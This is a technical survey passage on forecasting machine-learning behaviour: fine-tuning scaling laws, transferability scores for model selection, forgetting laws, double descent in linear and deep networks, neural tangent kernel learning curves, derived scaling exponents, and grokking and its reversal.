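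*Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (2024) deals with a different difficulty. A pretrained model behaves as if it had already seen some of the new task's data, and the law represents this head start by a constant, D_l:

$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D_l + D^{\beta}} + E$$

While D^β is much smaller than D_l, extra data barely lowers the loss. With enough data, the loss falls as an ordinary power law. Extrapolating a plain power law from a few small fine-tuning runs therefore tends to underestimate how much a large dataset would lower the loss.

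These laws mostly describe finished runs. Hernandez and colleagues found theirs after plotting the data in several other ways, and they fitted it to every dataset size in the low-data regime. They also tried to predict the performance of larger models from the shape of learning curves, but the results were too inaccurate to be worthwhile. In their most ambitious extrapolation, they estimate that pretraining gives a GPT-3-sized model the equivalent of 370 million characters of Python before it has trained on any. That model is a hundred times larger than their largest, and they call the estimate speculative.

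### Scores that rank models without fine-tuning

A developer choosing among dozens of public models may only need to know how they would rank on the new task. Transferability scores are meant to predict this ranking from one pass of each model over the task's labelled data, without training the network.

Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, proposed a score for classifiers, which they tested on images. It takes three steps:

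1. Run the pretrained model on every new image and record the probabilities it gives to its old labels, even if those labels make no sense for the image.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate how often each new label y goes with each old label z.
3. Predict the new labels from the old ones with this table, and average the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer.

$$\text{LEEP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{z}\hat P(y_i\mid z)\,\theta(x_i)_z$$

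Here θ(x_i)_z is the probability the model gives to old label z for image i. Suppose a model has only the labels "dog" and "car", and the new task is to tell wolves from buses, with equal numbers of each. If the model gives every wolf a 90% chance of being a dog and every bus an 80% chance of being a car, the table assigns the correct new label a probability of about 0.75, and LEEP is −0.29. A model that gave each label 50% every time would score −0.69.

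You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, dropped the old labels, which many pretrained models don't have. They took the list of numbers that a network computes for each example just before its output, called features, and asked how well a linear formula could predict the new labels from them. Choosing the best formula would reward overfitting. LogME instead averages over all possible weights w:

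$$p(y\mid F)=\int p(w)\,p(y\mid F,w)\,dw$$

F contains the features, y contains the labels, and p(w) is a bell curve centred on zero. The method automatically adjusts the bell curve's width and the assumed noise, then divides the logarithm of this probability by the number of examples to get the score. For one image model, computing the score took 50 seconds, while fine-tuning with a search for good settings took 161,000 seconds. In a language test, computing the score was 86 times faster than fine-tuning.

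Nguyen and colleagues made 200 tasks from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, by drawing between 2 and 100 of the classes at random. LEEP's correlation with accuracy was between 0.94 and 0.98, but on small balanced tasks with clean labels it was between 0.34 and 0.80. These tests ranked tasks for a given model. The researchers also compared nine models on a single task, CIFAR-100. LEEP worked well there if they retrained only the last layer, but neither LEEP nor any other score they tried worked well if they fine-tuned the whole network.

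Kaichao You and colleagues ranked pretrained models with a score called LogME. They evaluated the rankings with a weighted form of Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, with extra weight on the best models. Across ten models and nine image datasets, the lowest τ was about 0.5 and most were 0.7 or 0.8. Without the weights, a τ of 0.5 would mean that 75% of pairs were in the right order. LogME ordered the models perfectly on three of seven language tasks.

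Neither score has constants fitted to fine-tuning results, so these comparisons are fairer than an ordinary curve fit. But because the researchers chose the models, datasets and measures, and outsiders could not check that the scores were designed before the results came in, the evidence deserves about as much trust as a backtest.

### Why the rankings are unstable

Papers repeatedly disagreed about which of these scores was best. To investigate, Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022), in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, built 715,000 experiments, each with its own pool of models, target dataset and measure of success. They changed one of the three at a time and checked whether the scores still ranked in the same order from best to worst, measuring agreement on a scale where 1 means the order was always the same and 0 means no agreement.

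When the dataset changed, agreement was only 0.23 for image segmentation, which labels every pixel, compared with 0.62 for image classification. It was 0.53 for segmentation and 0.69 for classification when the measure changed, and 0.60 and 0.80 when the pool changed. LogME was the best score in 56% of the segmentation experiments and 17% of the classification experiments. NLEEP, an extension of LEEP, was best in 4% of the segmentation experiments and 73% of the classification experiments.

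Agostinelli and colleagues also repeated the kind of test that had given LEEP its highest correlations, in which the number of classes varies between tasks. LEEP's weighted τ averaged 0.876, but a score that only counted the classes got 0.866. When every task had the same number of classes, LEEP's weighted τ fell to 0.424. Much of LEEP's original success was therefore probably due to tasks with more classes being harder.

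The usual test for ranking models has a similar flaw. In *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) used one fixed ranking of the test's 11 models for every dataset. That ranking averaged a weighted τ of 0.91 across six datasets, compared with 0.57 for LogME, the best of the real scores. The comparison is a little unfair, because the fixed ranking alternates between two families of networks in a way that seems to copy the known results. Still, if one ranking fits every dataset so well, the test can't show whether a score picks the right model for a particular task. When the researchers kept only one model per family, every score's τ fell below 0.6 on all but two datasets.

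They also found that the size of a score difference was a poor guide to the size of the accuracy difference. On photographs of pets, a LogME gap of 0.09 could correspond to an accuracy gap of 2.5% or of 0.5%. Users need to know the size of the accuracy gain to decide whether a larger model is worth its cost.

The replies have mostly proposed better tests. Agostinelli and colleagues recommend averaging over many experiments, which identified a clearly best score within each scenario, though the best score differed between scenarios. Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh (2025), in *Benchmarking Transferability*, built a standard set of tests and still found that performance varied with the scenario. *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (2026) points out that earlier studies often drew a small dataset from a large one only once, so chance could also affect the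 ranking. None of this work shows that the early correlations were reliable. A score may still be useful for ruling out poor candidates, but a developer should check it against model size first.

### Forecasting the fine-tuned result

When language models are the same size, the obvious way to choose between them is by pretraining loss, or by perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* They fine-tuned 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model that differed in training objective, data mixture or filtering, and tried to predict which one in each pair would perform better afterwards.

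| Predictor | Common-sense reasoning | Questions with retrieved documents | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token perplexity | 31% | 37% | 33% |
| Score from a few examples in the prompt | 69% | 72% | 68% |
| Classifier trained on five indicators | 75% | 73% | 75% |

The table gives the share of pairs predicted correctly, averaged over 20 random splits. Each split trained the classifier on 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The prompt score comes from the retrieval task in all three columns.

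Perplexity was wrong two times in three, worse than a coin toss. A likely reason is that some models had been trained to fill in missing spans of text, which hurts next-token prediction but can help fine-tuning. Predictions that are wrong this often are still informative when reversed, and Zeng and colleagues think their classifier used this. The result doesn't contradict the finding that loss predicts ability when the training data stay the same, because these models' training data differed.

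The classifier was right about 90% of the time on the 20% of pairs with the largest gaps, and close to chance on the 20% with the smallest. It works better as a filter, because the best model was always among its top seven or eight. These results come from a backtest on held-out models from one family of experiments, so they don't show that the classifier would work on much larger models.

In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) used a set of decision trees to predict a fine-tuned model's accuracy on MMLU. The inputs were 14 properties of the fine-tuning dataset, such as its size and repetitiveness, and 10 measurements from 100 training steps, such as how fast the loss falls. They collected more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and held back 370 for a final test after fixing the choice of features. The root-mean-square error was 1.47 percentage points,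 and 95.1% of forecasts were within 3 points of the actual accuracy.

That is more accurate than most benchmark forecasts made from smaller models, but the task is easier because the predictor had been trained on hundreds of finished runs of the same model, with settings drawn from the same list. An error of 1.47 points is impressive only if scores vary by much more than that from run to run. The method makes most sense for a company that fine-tunes one model repeatedly. In an illustrative set of ten runs, six of which would have failed, screening cut computing time from about 30 GPU-hours to 18.7.

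### Forecasting how much a model forgets

Fine-tuning can also erase general knowledge. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured this as the rise in loss on the pretraining data, which is a separate matter from changes in a model's conduct. They fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, sometimes mixing in a small fraction p of the original data. The loss on pretraining data afterwards followed

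$$L_{\text{after}} = L_{\text{before}} + A\,\frac{D_F^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

where D_F is now the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens. More fine-tuning data cause more forgetting, and larger models forget less. Mixing in old data has the same effect in the formula as enlarging the model.

For scientific papers, the fitted constants are A = 1,523, B = 544, α = 0.74, β = 0.30 and E = 0.06. With 30 million tokens of papers and no old data, the formula predicts a rise of about 0.68 for the smallest model and 0.11 for the largest. If 1% of the mixture is old data, 1 + Bp is 6.4, and the predicted rise for the smallest model shrinks to about 0.22. The old data had little effect on how well the models learned the new material.

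When the researchers refitted the law to random resamples of their runs, its average error was about 0.5% of the loss. For a loss of 3, that is 0.015, which is tiny compared with the smallest model's rise but about a seventh of the largest model's. Resampling tests the law only within the range of sizes already trained, so the law's error on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters could be much larger.

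## Double descent and learning curves from solvable linear models

The fitted laws for loss, benchmark scores and forgetting take their constants from finished training runs, but solvable models can give the test error without any such runs. The best-known result of this kind is double descent, in which test error falls, rises to a peak and falls again as a model gets more parameters. In many cases, a model does worst on new data when it can only just fit its training data, and a much larger one does well, whereas textbooks taught that a model able to fit its training data perfectly would usually do badly on new data.

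Physicists calculated this peak for simple learners around 1990, almost three decades before it got its name. Until 2017, nobody seems to have used their results to predict how multilayer networks would behave.

### The early calculations

*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the peak to a 1989 experiment by F. Vallet and colleagues, who trained linear classifiers on artificial data and plotted their error against the number of training examples. A year later Manfred Opper and colleagues proved that, in certain very large systems, the error peaks when there are as many examples as parameters and falls on either side. In 1992 Anders Krogh and John Hertz worked out how noise and weight decay affect a linear network's error on new data. Robert Duin found similar curves on real data in 2000. He plotted error against the number of features (input variables),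 much as researchers plot double descent today.

All of this concerned simple learners, some of which had no peak. The support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest gap, improved steadily in Duin's experiments. Later work cited in *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) found that a related training loss produces a peak, but typically when examples outnumber features. The early theory therefore gave no clear reason to expect a peak in every kind of network, or in the same place.

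### Deriving the peak

Suppose each example has p features, which are independent random numbers from a standard bell curve. The label is a weighted sum of the features, with true weights β, plus noise of variance σ². Least squares chooses the weights that minimise the squared error on n examples. If p is smaller than n, those weights differ from the true ones by

$$\hat\beta-\beta=(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}\varepsilon$$

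where X is the table of training features, with one row per example, and ε is the noise in the training labels. The expected squared length of this difference is the error that noise adds on new examples. It equals σ² times the sum of the expected diagonal entries of (XᵀX)⁻¹.

Each diagonal entry is 1 divided by the squared length of the part of one feature's column that the other columns can't reproduce. The column contains n numbers and the other p − 1 columns account for p − 1 directions, which leaves n − p + 1. The squared length of what remains follows a chi-squared distribution with that many degrees of freedom, and the average of its reciprocal is 1/(n − p − 1). Adding up the p entries gives a noise term of

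$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1}\qquad (p\le n-2)$$

When p is close to n, each feature is nearly a linear combination of the others in the training data. Fitting even a little noise then requires very large weights that cancel each other there but not on new examples.

If p is larger than n, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the one with the smallest squared length. The same calculation, with examples and features swapped, gives

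$$\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1}\qquad (p\ge n+2)$$

The error now also includes a bias term, ‖β‖²(1 − n/p), because the examples determine the weights in only n of the p directions and the rest stay at zero.

*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) proved the full formula, including when the model uses only some of the relevant features. It credits the half with p below n to Leo Breiman and David Freedman in 1983. The omitted features act as extra noise. If the total signal is 1 and the omitted features carry a share s of it, the expected error is (s + σ²)(1 + p/(n − p − 1)) below the peak and (1 − s)(1 − n/p) + (s + σ²)(1 + n/(p − n − 1)) above it. The table applies these formulas to 100 examples, 200 equally useful features and a noise variance of 0.04.

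| Features used (p) | Noise multiplier | Expected test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.04 |
| 50 | 50/49 = 1.02 | 1.60 |
| 90 | 90/9 = 10 | 6.49 |
| 98 | 98/1 = 98 | 54.5 |
| 99 to 101 | Infinite | Infinite |
| 150 | 100/49 = 2.04 | 1.13 |
| 200 | 100/99 = 1.01 | 0.58 |

The noise multiplier is almost the same at 50 features as at 200, but the model with 200 has much lower error because it leaves out no features. This example has no first descent because every feature added before the peak increases the error. Belkin, Hsu and Xu also showed that the best size can be below n when a model adds the most useful features first. The location of the peak depends only on the numbers of features and training examples, but whether a very large model beats a small one depends on the data.

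The formula also implies that more data can hurt. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, fixed the number of features d at 1,000 and varied the number of examples. While n is below d, the error above the noise floor is approximately

$$\left(1-\frac{n}{d}\right)\|\beta\|^2+\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{d-n}$$

With a signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the error is lowest at 900 examples, where it is 0.19. Increasing the data by a tenth, to 990 examples, raises the error about fivefold, to 1.00. The average of 50 simulated trials closely matched the formula.

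### From linear models to neural networks

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, calculated how the error of a linear network changes during training. Each independent direction in the training inputs has an eigenvalue λ, which measures how much the inputs vary along it. After training for a time t, noise adds an error in that direction of

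$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\left(1-e^{-\lambda t/\tau}\right)^2$$

where τ is a constant set by the learning rate. Directions with small eigenvalues do the most damage, but they are also the slowest to learn, so stopping early avoids most of it. When there are as many parameters as examples, many eigenvalues are close to zero. In a larger network some are exactly zero, which means no learning happens in those directions, and the rest move away from zero.

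They then checked whether the same pattern held in nonlinear networks. A "teacher" network with 30 hidden units generated 300 noisy examples for "student" networks of many sizes. When they trained only the output weights, overtraining (the harm from training too long) peaked near 300 hidden units. When they trained both layers, each hidden unit had 15 input weights and one output weight, so the number of weights would match the number of examples at about 19 hidden units. The measured peak was roughly at that size.

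The linear theory predicted the size of the error less accurately. It implies that error at the peak grows without limit as training continues, but the error levelled off in the fully trained networks. The second descent also didn't go below the first in that experiment. Without early stopping, the best student had only about 5 hidden units. In telling handwritten 7s from 9s, the peak was still visible but less distinct, partly because training had to be much shorter.

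These tests checked novel predictions. The most impressive was the location of the peak in test error, because it required no fitted constants. The peak moved from 300 units to about 19 when the number of trainable weights per unit changed, and a rule of thumb about network size would not have predicted that shift.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, named double descent and showed it in two-layer networks and random forests, which average many decision trees. They suggested that people might have overlooked it because statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features or used regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. Loog and colleagues replied that people had not overlooked the earlier work. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional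 Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, extended the calculation to features produced by a random one-layer network.

Belkin's team also proposed that a network with several outputs should need about as many parameters as examples times classes to fit its training data. For 4,000 handwritten digits in ten classes, this gives 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units, which matched the experiment.

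The same count suggests that a network may need a billion parameters to fit ImageNet, which has about a million images in a thousand classes. That estimate was far too high. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained a network with fewer than 30 million parameters on ImageNet with random labels, and it fit about 95% of the images. The count assumes that every output must match an exact number, but a classifier only has to give the right class the highest score. The count therefore does not reliably predict where the peak occurs in deep classifiers.

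### Deep networks, longer training and more data

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, replaced the parameter count with a measurement. They defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches a training error close to zero:

$$\text{EMC}=\max\{\,n : \text{average training error on } n \text{ examples}\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

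They hypothesize that test error behaves unusually when this number is close to the actual number of training examples. When it is far above or below the number of examples, any change that raises complexity should lower test error. Training for longer raises complexity, so a large network's test error could fall, rise and fall again during a single run. Adding examples can turn a network that fits its data easily into one that barely fits, so more data could increase its test error.

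The tests varied the width of networks for translation and image classification. In the main example, the researchers trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 after giving 15% of the training images random labels. Test error peaked at about the width where training error reached zero. Adding label noise, data or random alterations of the images moved the peak towards larger networks, as the hypothesis implies.

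With 20% label noise, large networks showed double descent over training time. Medium-sized networks got better and then worse, and small ones kept improving. In German-to-English translation, some transformers did worse when trained on 18,000 sentences than on 4,000. For some convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, four times as much data didn't help.

Double descent did not appear in every experiment. Without added label noise, most of the CIFAR-10 curves flattened near the critical model size instead of peaking, although curves for CIFAR-100 and translation did peak as model size increased. The summary of the experiments lists no double descent over training time without added label noise.

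According to *Deep Double Descent*, OpenAI's summary of the work, the peak in test error occurs "predictably" where models can barely fit their training data. A forecaster can locate this risky region from training error alone, but the hypothesis doesn't predict how high the peak will be or how wide the region is. Nakkiran and colleagues chose ε = 0.1 by rule of thumb and didn't define "sufficiently" above or below the threshold. Within the critical region, the hypothesis allows test error to rise or fall, so no result there could contradict it. It is also unclear how much of the hypothesis came before the experiments. The hypothesis is best treated as a qualitative novel prediction.

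Another result supports the explanation from linear models. If the peak comes from sensitivity to the particular training data, averaging several networks should help most near the peak. Combining the votes of five networks did help most there.

### Why well-tuned training often has no peak

The experiments in *Deep Double Descent* mostly used no weight decay. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) studied ridge regression, which closely resembles weight decay and adds a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weight vector. They proved that with normally distributed features of equal variance and the best choice of λ, expected test error never rises as examples are added. They also proved a similar result for increasing model size.

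The reason is visible in the noise term. Without the penalty, a direction in which the training data have singular value g (a measure of their spread) contributes σ²/g², which has no upper limit. With the penalty, it contributes

$$\frac{\sigma^2 g^2}{(g^2+\lambda)^2}\le\frac{\sigma^2}{4\lambda}$$

The best λ is dσ²/‖β‖², regardless of the number of examples. With 500 features, a noise variance of 0.25 and a signal of 1, λ is 125 and each direction adds at most 0.0005, so all 500 together add at most 0.25.

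The guarantee fails for one unusual data distribution, in which noise varies from example to example and more data still hurts even with the best penalty. There was no proof for ordinary convolutional networks, but tuning weight decay smoothed out the peak in tests. Early stopping usually removed the peak too, although one family of residual networks on CIFAR-100 still showed one even when training stopped at the best moment.

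Double descent is therefore a prediction about networks trained for a long time on limited data with little regularization. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models. Advani and Saxe's analysis gives a reason to expect this. They point out that a learner can't overtrain if it sees each example only once, and language models usually go through most of their pretraining data about once. Repeating a small dataset many times brings back the risk of overtraining.

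Some researchers object to using the number of parameters as the horizontal axis. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) measured how many parameters a network effectively uses when it makes predictions on new images. Past the peak, larger networks did not effectively use more parameters, which is compatible with the textbook curve. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) similarly argues that the data determine each parameter less strongly as the signal spreads over more parameters. Both papers explain a curve that was already known, so they don't count as forecasts.

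### The order in which deep linear networks learn

A deep linear network has several layers but no nonlinear functions between them. Its output is a weighted sum of the inputs, as in ordinary regression, but it learns differently because its layers' weights multiply each other. In 2014 Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli found an exact solution for how such a network learns, given certain inputs and starting weights.

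They divided the relation between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, each with a strength s. In a network with two layers of weights, the amount a of a pattern that the network has learned is the product of a weight in each layer. If the two weights start equal, then

$$\tau\,\frac{da}{dt}=2a(s-a)$$

Learning is slow while a is close to zero, speeds up, and slows again near s. If a starts at a₀, the network has learned half the pattern at time

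$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right)$$

With a₀ = 0.001, a pattern of strength 2 reaches the halfway point at 1.9τ, one of strength 1 at 3.5τ and one of strength 0.5 at 6.2τ. The theory predicts the order and timing of learning, as well as the long plateaus between fairly sudden improvements.

Linear networks that started from small random weights followed the calculated curves closely. Networks with tanh units learned the patterns in the same order, though with some delay. Advani and Saxe later reduced the training of a deep linear network with one output to equations whose number doesn't grow with depth. These equations also matched simulations that started from small weights.

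For a modern network, the predicted order of learning is more useful than the predicted timing. Simon and colleagues cite several studies in which nonlinear networks learned simple functions before complex ones. But the timing formula requires a list of patterns and their strengths, which nobody knows how to write for a language model before training. The exact solution also assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and starting weights that line up with the patterns, and neither condition holds in practice.

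### Predicting test error with the neural tangent kernel

Another way to make a network solvable is to keep it nonlinear in its inputs but treat it as linear in its parameters. For small changes to the starting parameters θ₀, the output is approximately

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^{\top}(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The neural tangent kernel, introduced by Arthur Jacot and colleagues in 2018, measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on another:

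$$K(x,x')=\sum_j \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_j}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_j}$$

The sum runs over all the parameters, with the slopes taken at the parameters' starting values. In one infinite-width limit, each parameter barely moves, but the combined changes are enough to fit the data. The kernel then stays fixed, and training on squared error becomes kernel regression, which is linear regression on a fixed set of features.

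To predict the test error, researchers divide the kernel into patterns, each with an eigenvalue λᵢ that sets how easily the network learns it. They also measure how much of the target function lies in each pattern, written vᵢ². Abdulkadir Canatar and colleagues derived an equation for the test error in 2021, and Jamie Simon, Dhruva Karkada and colleagues put it in a simpler form in 2023. In that form, the first step is to find the number κ for which

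$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_i=n,\qquad \mathcal{L}_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}$$

Each 𝓛ᵢ, a "learnability" between 0 and 1, is the expected fraction of a pattern that the network learns from n examples. Learnabilities always add up to n, so the patterns compete for a fixed budget. The expected test error is

$$\frac{n}{n-\sum_i \mathcal{L}_i^2}\left(\sum_i(1-\mathcal{L}_i)^2v_i^2+\sigma^2\right)$$

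Suppose a kernel has 10 patterns with eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 with eigenvalue 0.001. With 20 examples, κ is about 0.091, so the network learns about 92% of each strong pattern and 1% of each weak one. If the target has total size 1, contains no noise and consists only of strong patterns, the test error is about 0.012. The same network with the same number of examples has an error of about 1.70 on a target of the same size made of weak patterns, which is worse than always guessing zero.

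The double descent calculation is a special case of the formula. With p equal eigenvalues and n below p, every learnability is n/p, and the noise and bias terms are the same as those for least squares with many features.

Simon and colleagues report that the formula accurately predicts the test error of networks in this linearized regime. It has no constants fitted to learning curves, so it is a much stronger theory than a power law with adjustable exponents. But it requires the kernel's eigenvalues on the actual data, which usually come from a large numerical calculation.

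*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025), by Karkada and colleagues, reduced what a forecaster has to measure. For a common class of kernels, it approximated the patterns by polynomials of the inputs, so the forecast needs only the covariance of the inputs and the amount of the target that each polynomial explains. Karkada and colleagues proved the approximation for Gaussian data and found that it also worked well on several real image datasets.

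#### Where the kernel gets it wrong

The kernel is fixed before training, so it can't describe a network that changes its internal features to suit the task. This matters most for the amount of data required. For example, suppose the target is a cubic function of one hidden direction in a 100-dimensional input. A kernel that treats all directions alike assigns similar eigenvalues to each of about 171,700 cubic terms. Since each example adds only one unit of learnability, learning even half of each term takes more than 85,000 examples. A network that finds the hidden direction can ignore nearly all of those terms.

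Theorists have proved such advantages for several artificial tasks. Nikhil Vyas and colleagues found in 2022 that kernels also improve more slowly with data than real networks do. Simon and colleagues therefore say that linearized models often overestimate how much data a network needs.

A forecaster also has to know which regime a network is in, and size alone doesn't determine that. In an experiment first done by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues, a network with 200 hidden units was trained to match a teacher network with three. The weights barely changed during training when the output was multiplied by 30, as the kernel theory assumes, but they grew and lined up with the teacher's when it was multiplied by 0.1. The μP scaling rules produce the second behaviour in very wide networks. The kernel theory may suit fine-tuning better, because recent work suggests that language models stay close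 to the linearized regime during it.

### Deriving scaling exponents without fitting them

The kernel formula also suggests where power laws come from. Suppose the share of the target in the i-th pattern falls as i^(−1−b). With n examples, the network learns roughly the first n patterns, and the part it has not learned adds up to

$$\sum_{i>n} i^{-1-b}\approx\frac{n^{-b}}{b}$$

The loss therefore falls as n^(−b), as long as b isn't too large. If b is 0.3, ten times more data halves the loss. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, 2022) applies this idea to a model with both a limited dataset and a limited number of random features. In that model, power laws in the data produce power laws in the loss, and performance levels off when the data's power law ends. This explains the shape of a scaling law, but a forecaster still needs the right value of b.

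In 2020, Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan used a geometric argument to propose that the exponent for model size is about 4/d, where d is the number of dimensions along which the data really vary. The exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan's team had measured for language models would imply about 53 dimensions. But d is hard to measure for text, so it is easier to use the formula to explain a known exponent than to predict a new one.

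*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* is a more direct attempt. It uses two properties of text. The correlation between two tokens falls with the distance t between them, roughly as t^(−β), and the uncertainty about the next token falls towards its floor as the context gets longer, roughly as t^(−γ). A dataset of D tokens can reveal a correlation only if it is larger than the sampling noise, which shrinks as 1/√D. The longest useful context therefore grows as D^(1/(2β)), and the reducible loss should fall as

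$$D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

If β were 1 and γ were 0.3, the exponent would be 0.15, and ten times more text would cut the reducible loss by about 29%. The tests described earlier used GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models and mostly agreed with the formula. The researchers say no earlier theory could predict these exponents for any modern language model trained on natural text.

The formula has no free parameters, but its inputs take work to estimate. Nearly every long string of text occurs only once, so we can't measure how uncertain the next token is after a long context by counting, and estimating it generally takes a trained model. The theory also covers only the limit set by data, so it doesn't give the exponents for model size or compute that a developer needs to plan a large run.

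Precision is another obstacle. In the earlier worked example, the exponent had to be accurate to about 0.0013 to forecast loss at 300 times the compute. No one has shown that an exponent derived from data statistics is that accurate for a large language model, so developers still estimate exponents by fitting curves to small runs.

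## Grokking: predictions of reversal, partial generalization and delay

In grokking, a network answers all its training questions correctly, does no better than chance on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly gets nearly all of those right too. No theory had predicted this. A team at Google DeepMind later used an explanation of grokking to predict two kinds of behaviour that nobody had reported, and then found both. In 2026 other researchers published formulas for the length of the delay, but these rely on constants measured in the networks themselves.

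### The original finding and the circuit behind it

The first examples came from modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, for instance, 90 + 10 is 3. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of a table of such operations and tested them on the rest. The networks received each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 4 comes before 5.

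In the best-known run, a network trained on half the table for division modulo 97. Its training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly changed for 100,000 steps and took close to a million to reach the same level. As in double descent over training time, the test loss rose and then fell again.

The delay grew quickly as the training data shrank. When the network trained on 25% to 30% of the entries in a table of permutations of five objects, each further 1% removed raised the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. Weight decay helped more than any other change the researchers tried, but they left it out of the division run to show how late generalization can begin. That run later became a problem for theories that depend on weight decay.

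Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113. After grokking, it treated each number as an angle on a circle and added numbers by adding angles. Its score for a possible answer c to a + b was approximately a weighted sum of waves:

$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

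For the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so every cosine equals 1. The network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these five waves have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2. When the researchers kept only these waves in the network's output, its loss fell by 70%, which is good evidence that they had found the real mechanism.

They could then look for the same waves earlier in training. The network memorised its data in the first 1,400 passes, built the circular mechanism between passes 1,400 and 9,400 while test loss stayed flat, and then lost the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped only during this last stage, although the network had been changing gradually.

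This was an explanation after the fact, because the measurements require the five values of k, which the researchers read off the finished network. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they could not predict when the jump would come.

### The competition argument

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed a reason for the switch. They call an internal mechanism that turns inputs into answers a circuit, and they assume that two kinds can fit the training data. A memorising circuit stores the answers, and a generalising circuit computes them. Their argument has four steps:

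1. Training finds the memorising circuit first because it is quicker to learn.
2. Training continues after every answer is right, because the loss still falls when the network becomes more confident. More confidence requires larger logits (the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities), and larger logits usually require larger parameters.
3. Weight decay pushes the other way. It adds a penalty proportional to the squared parameter norm, which is the sum of the squares of all the parameters.
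4. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with a smaller parameter norm. Training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

If the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one, it gradually replaces it and test accuracy rises. Varma and colleagues tested this reasoning in a small simulation that used two fixed lookup tables as the circuits. Grokking appeared when the generalising table was more efficient and slower to learn. When they made it less efficient, test loss never fell. When both tables were equally quick to learn, test loss fell immediately.

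The new predictions came from asking how each circuit's efficiency depends on the amount of training data. A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the dataset grows because it has to store every added example. A generalising circuit stays equally efficient because it already gives the right answer for new examples. Memorising should therefore be the more efficient of the two only when there are few examples, and there should be a critical dataset size at which they are equally efficient.

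Suppose, for illustration, that memorising needs half a unit of squared norm per example and the generalising circuit needs 500 units regardless of the number of examples. The critical size is then 1,000 examples, where the two norms are equal. Weight decay favours the generalising circuit at 2,000 examples, where memorising needs 1,000 units, and favours memorising at 500 examples, where it needs only 250. Stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits but doesn't change which has the smaller norm, so it shouldn't move the critical size.

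### Four predictions and their tests

The researchers tested the argument on one-layer transformers, mainly with addition modulo 113, where the full table has 12,769 sums.

They first measured the parameter norm that memorising and generalising networks needed to produce the same logits. To get networks that could only memorise, they trained on random labels. To get networks that only generalised, they trained on large datasets and checked that more than 95% of the output came from the circular mechanism. As predicted, memorising networks needed a larger norm when the dataset was larger, and generalising networks did not. However, the norm varied a lot between random starting points, and some memorising networks needed a smaller norm than the generalising ones.

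The next prediction was that grokking could be reversed. If a network that has generalised continues training on a dataset below the critical size, memorising becomes more efficient than generalising, and the network should go back to memorising. Varma and colleagues call this "ungrokking". Networks often forget an old task when they train on new data, but here the researchers only removed old data.

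They trained networks on the full table and then on small subsets of it. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell from perfect to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed perfect. The transition was sharp, as predicted, although some networks near it ended with middling test accuracy. Ungrokking also occurred on many of the nine other tasks they tried.

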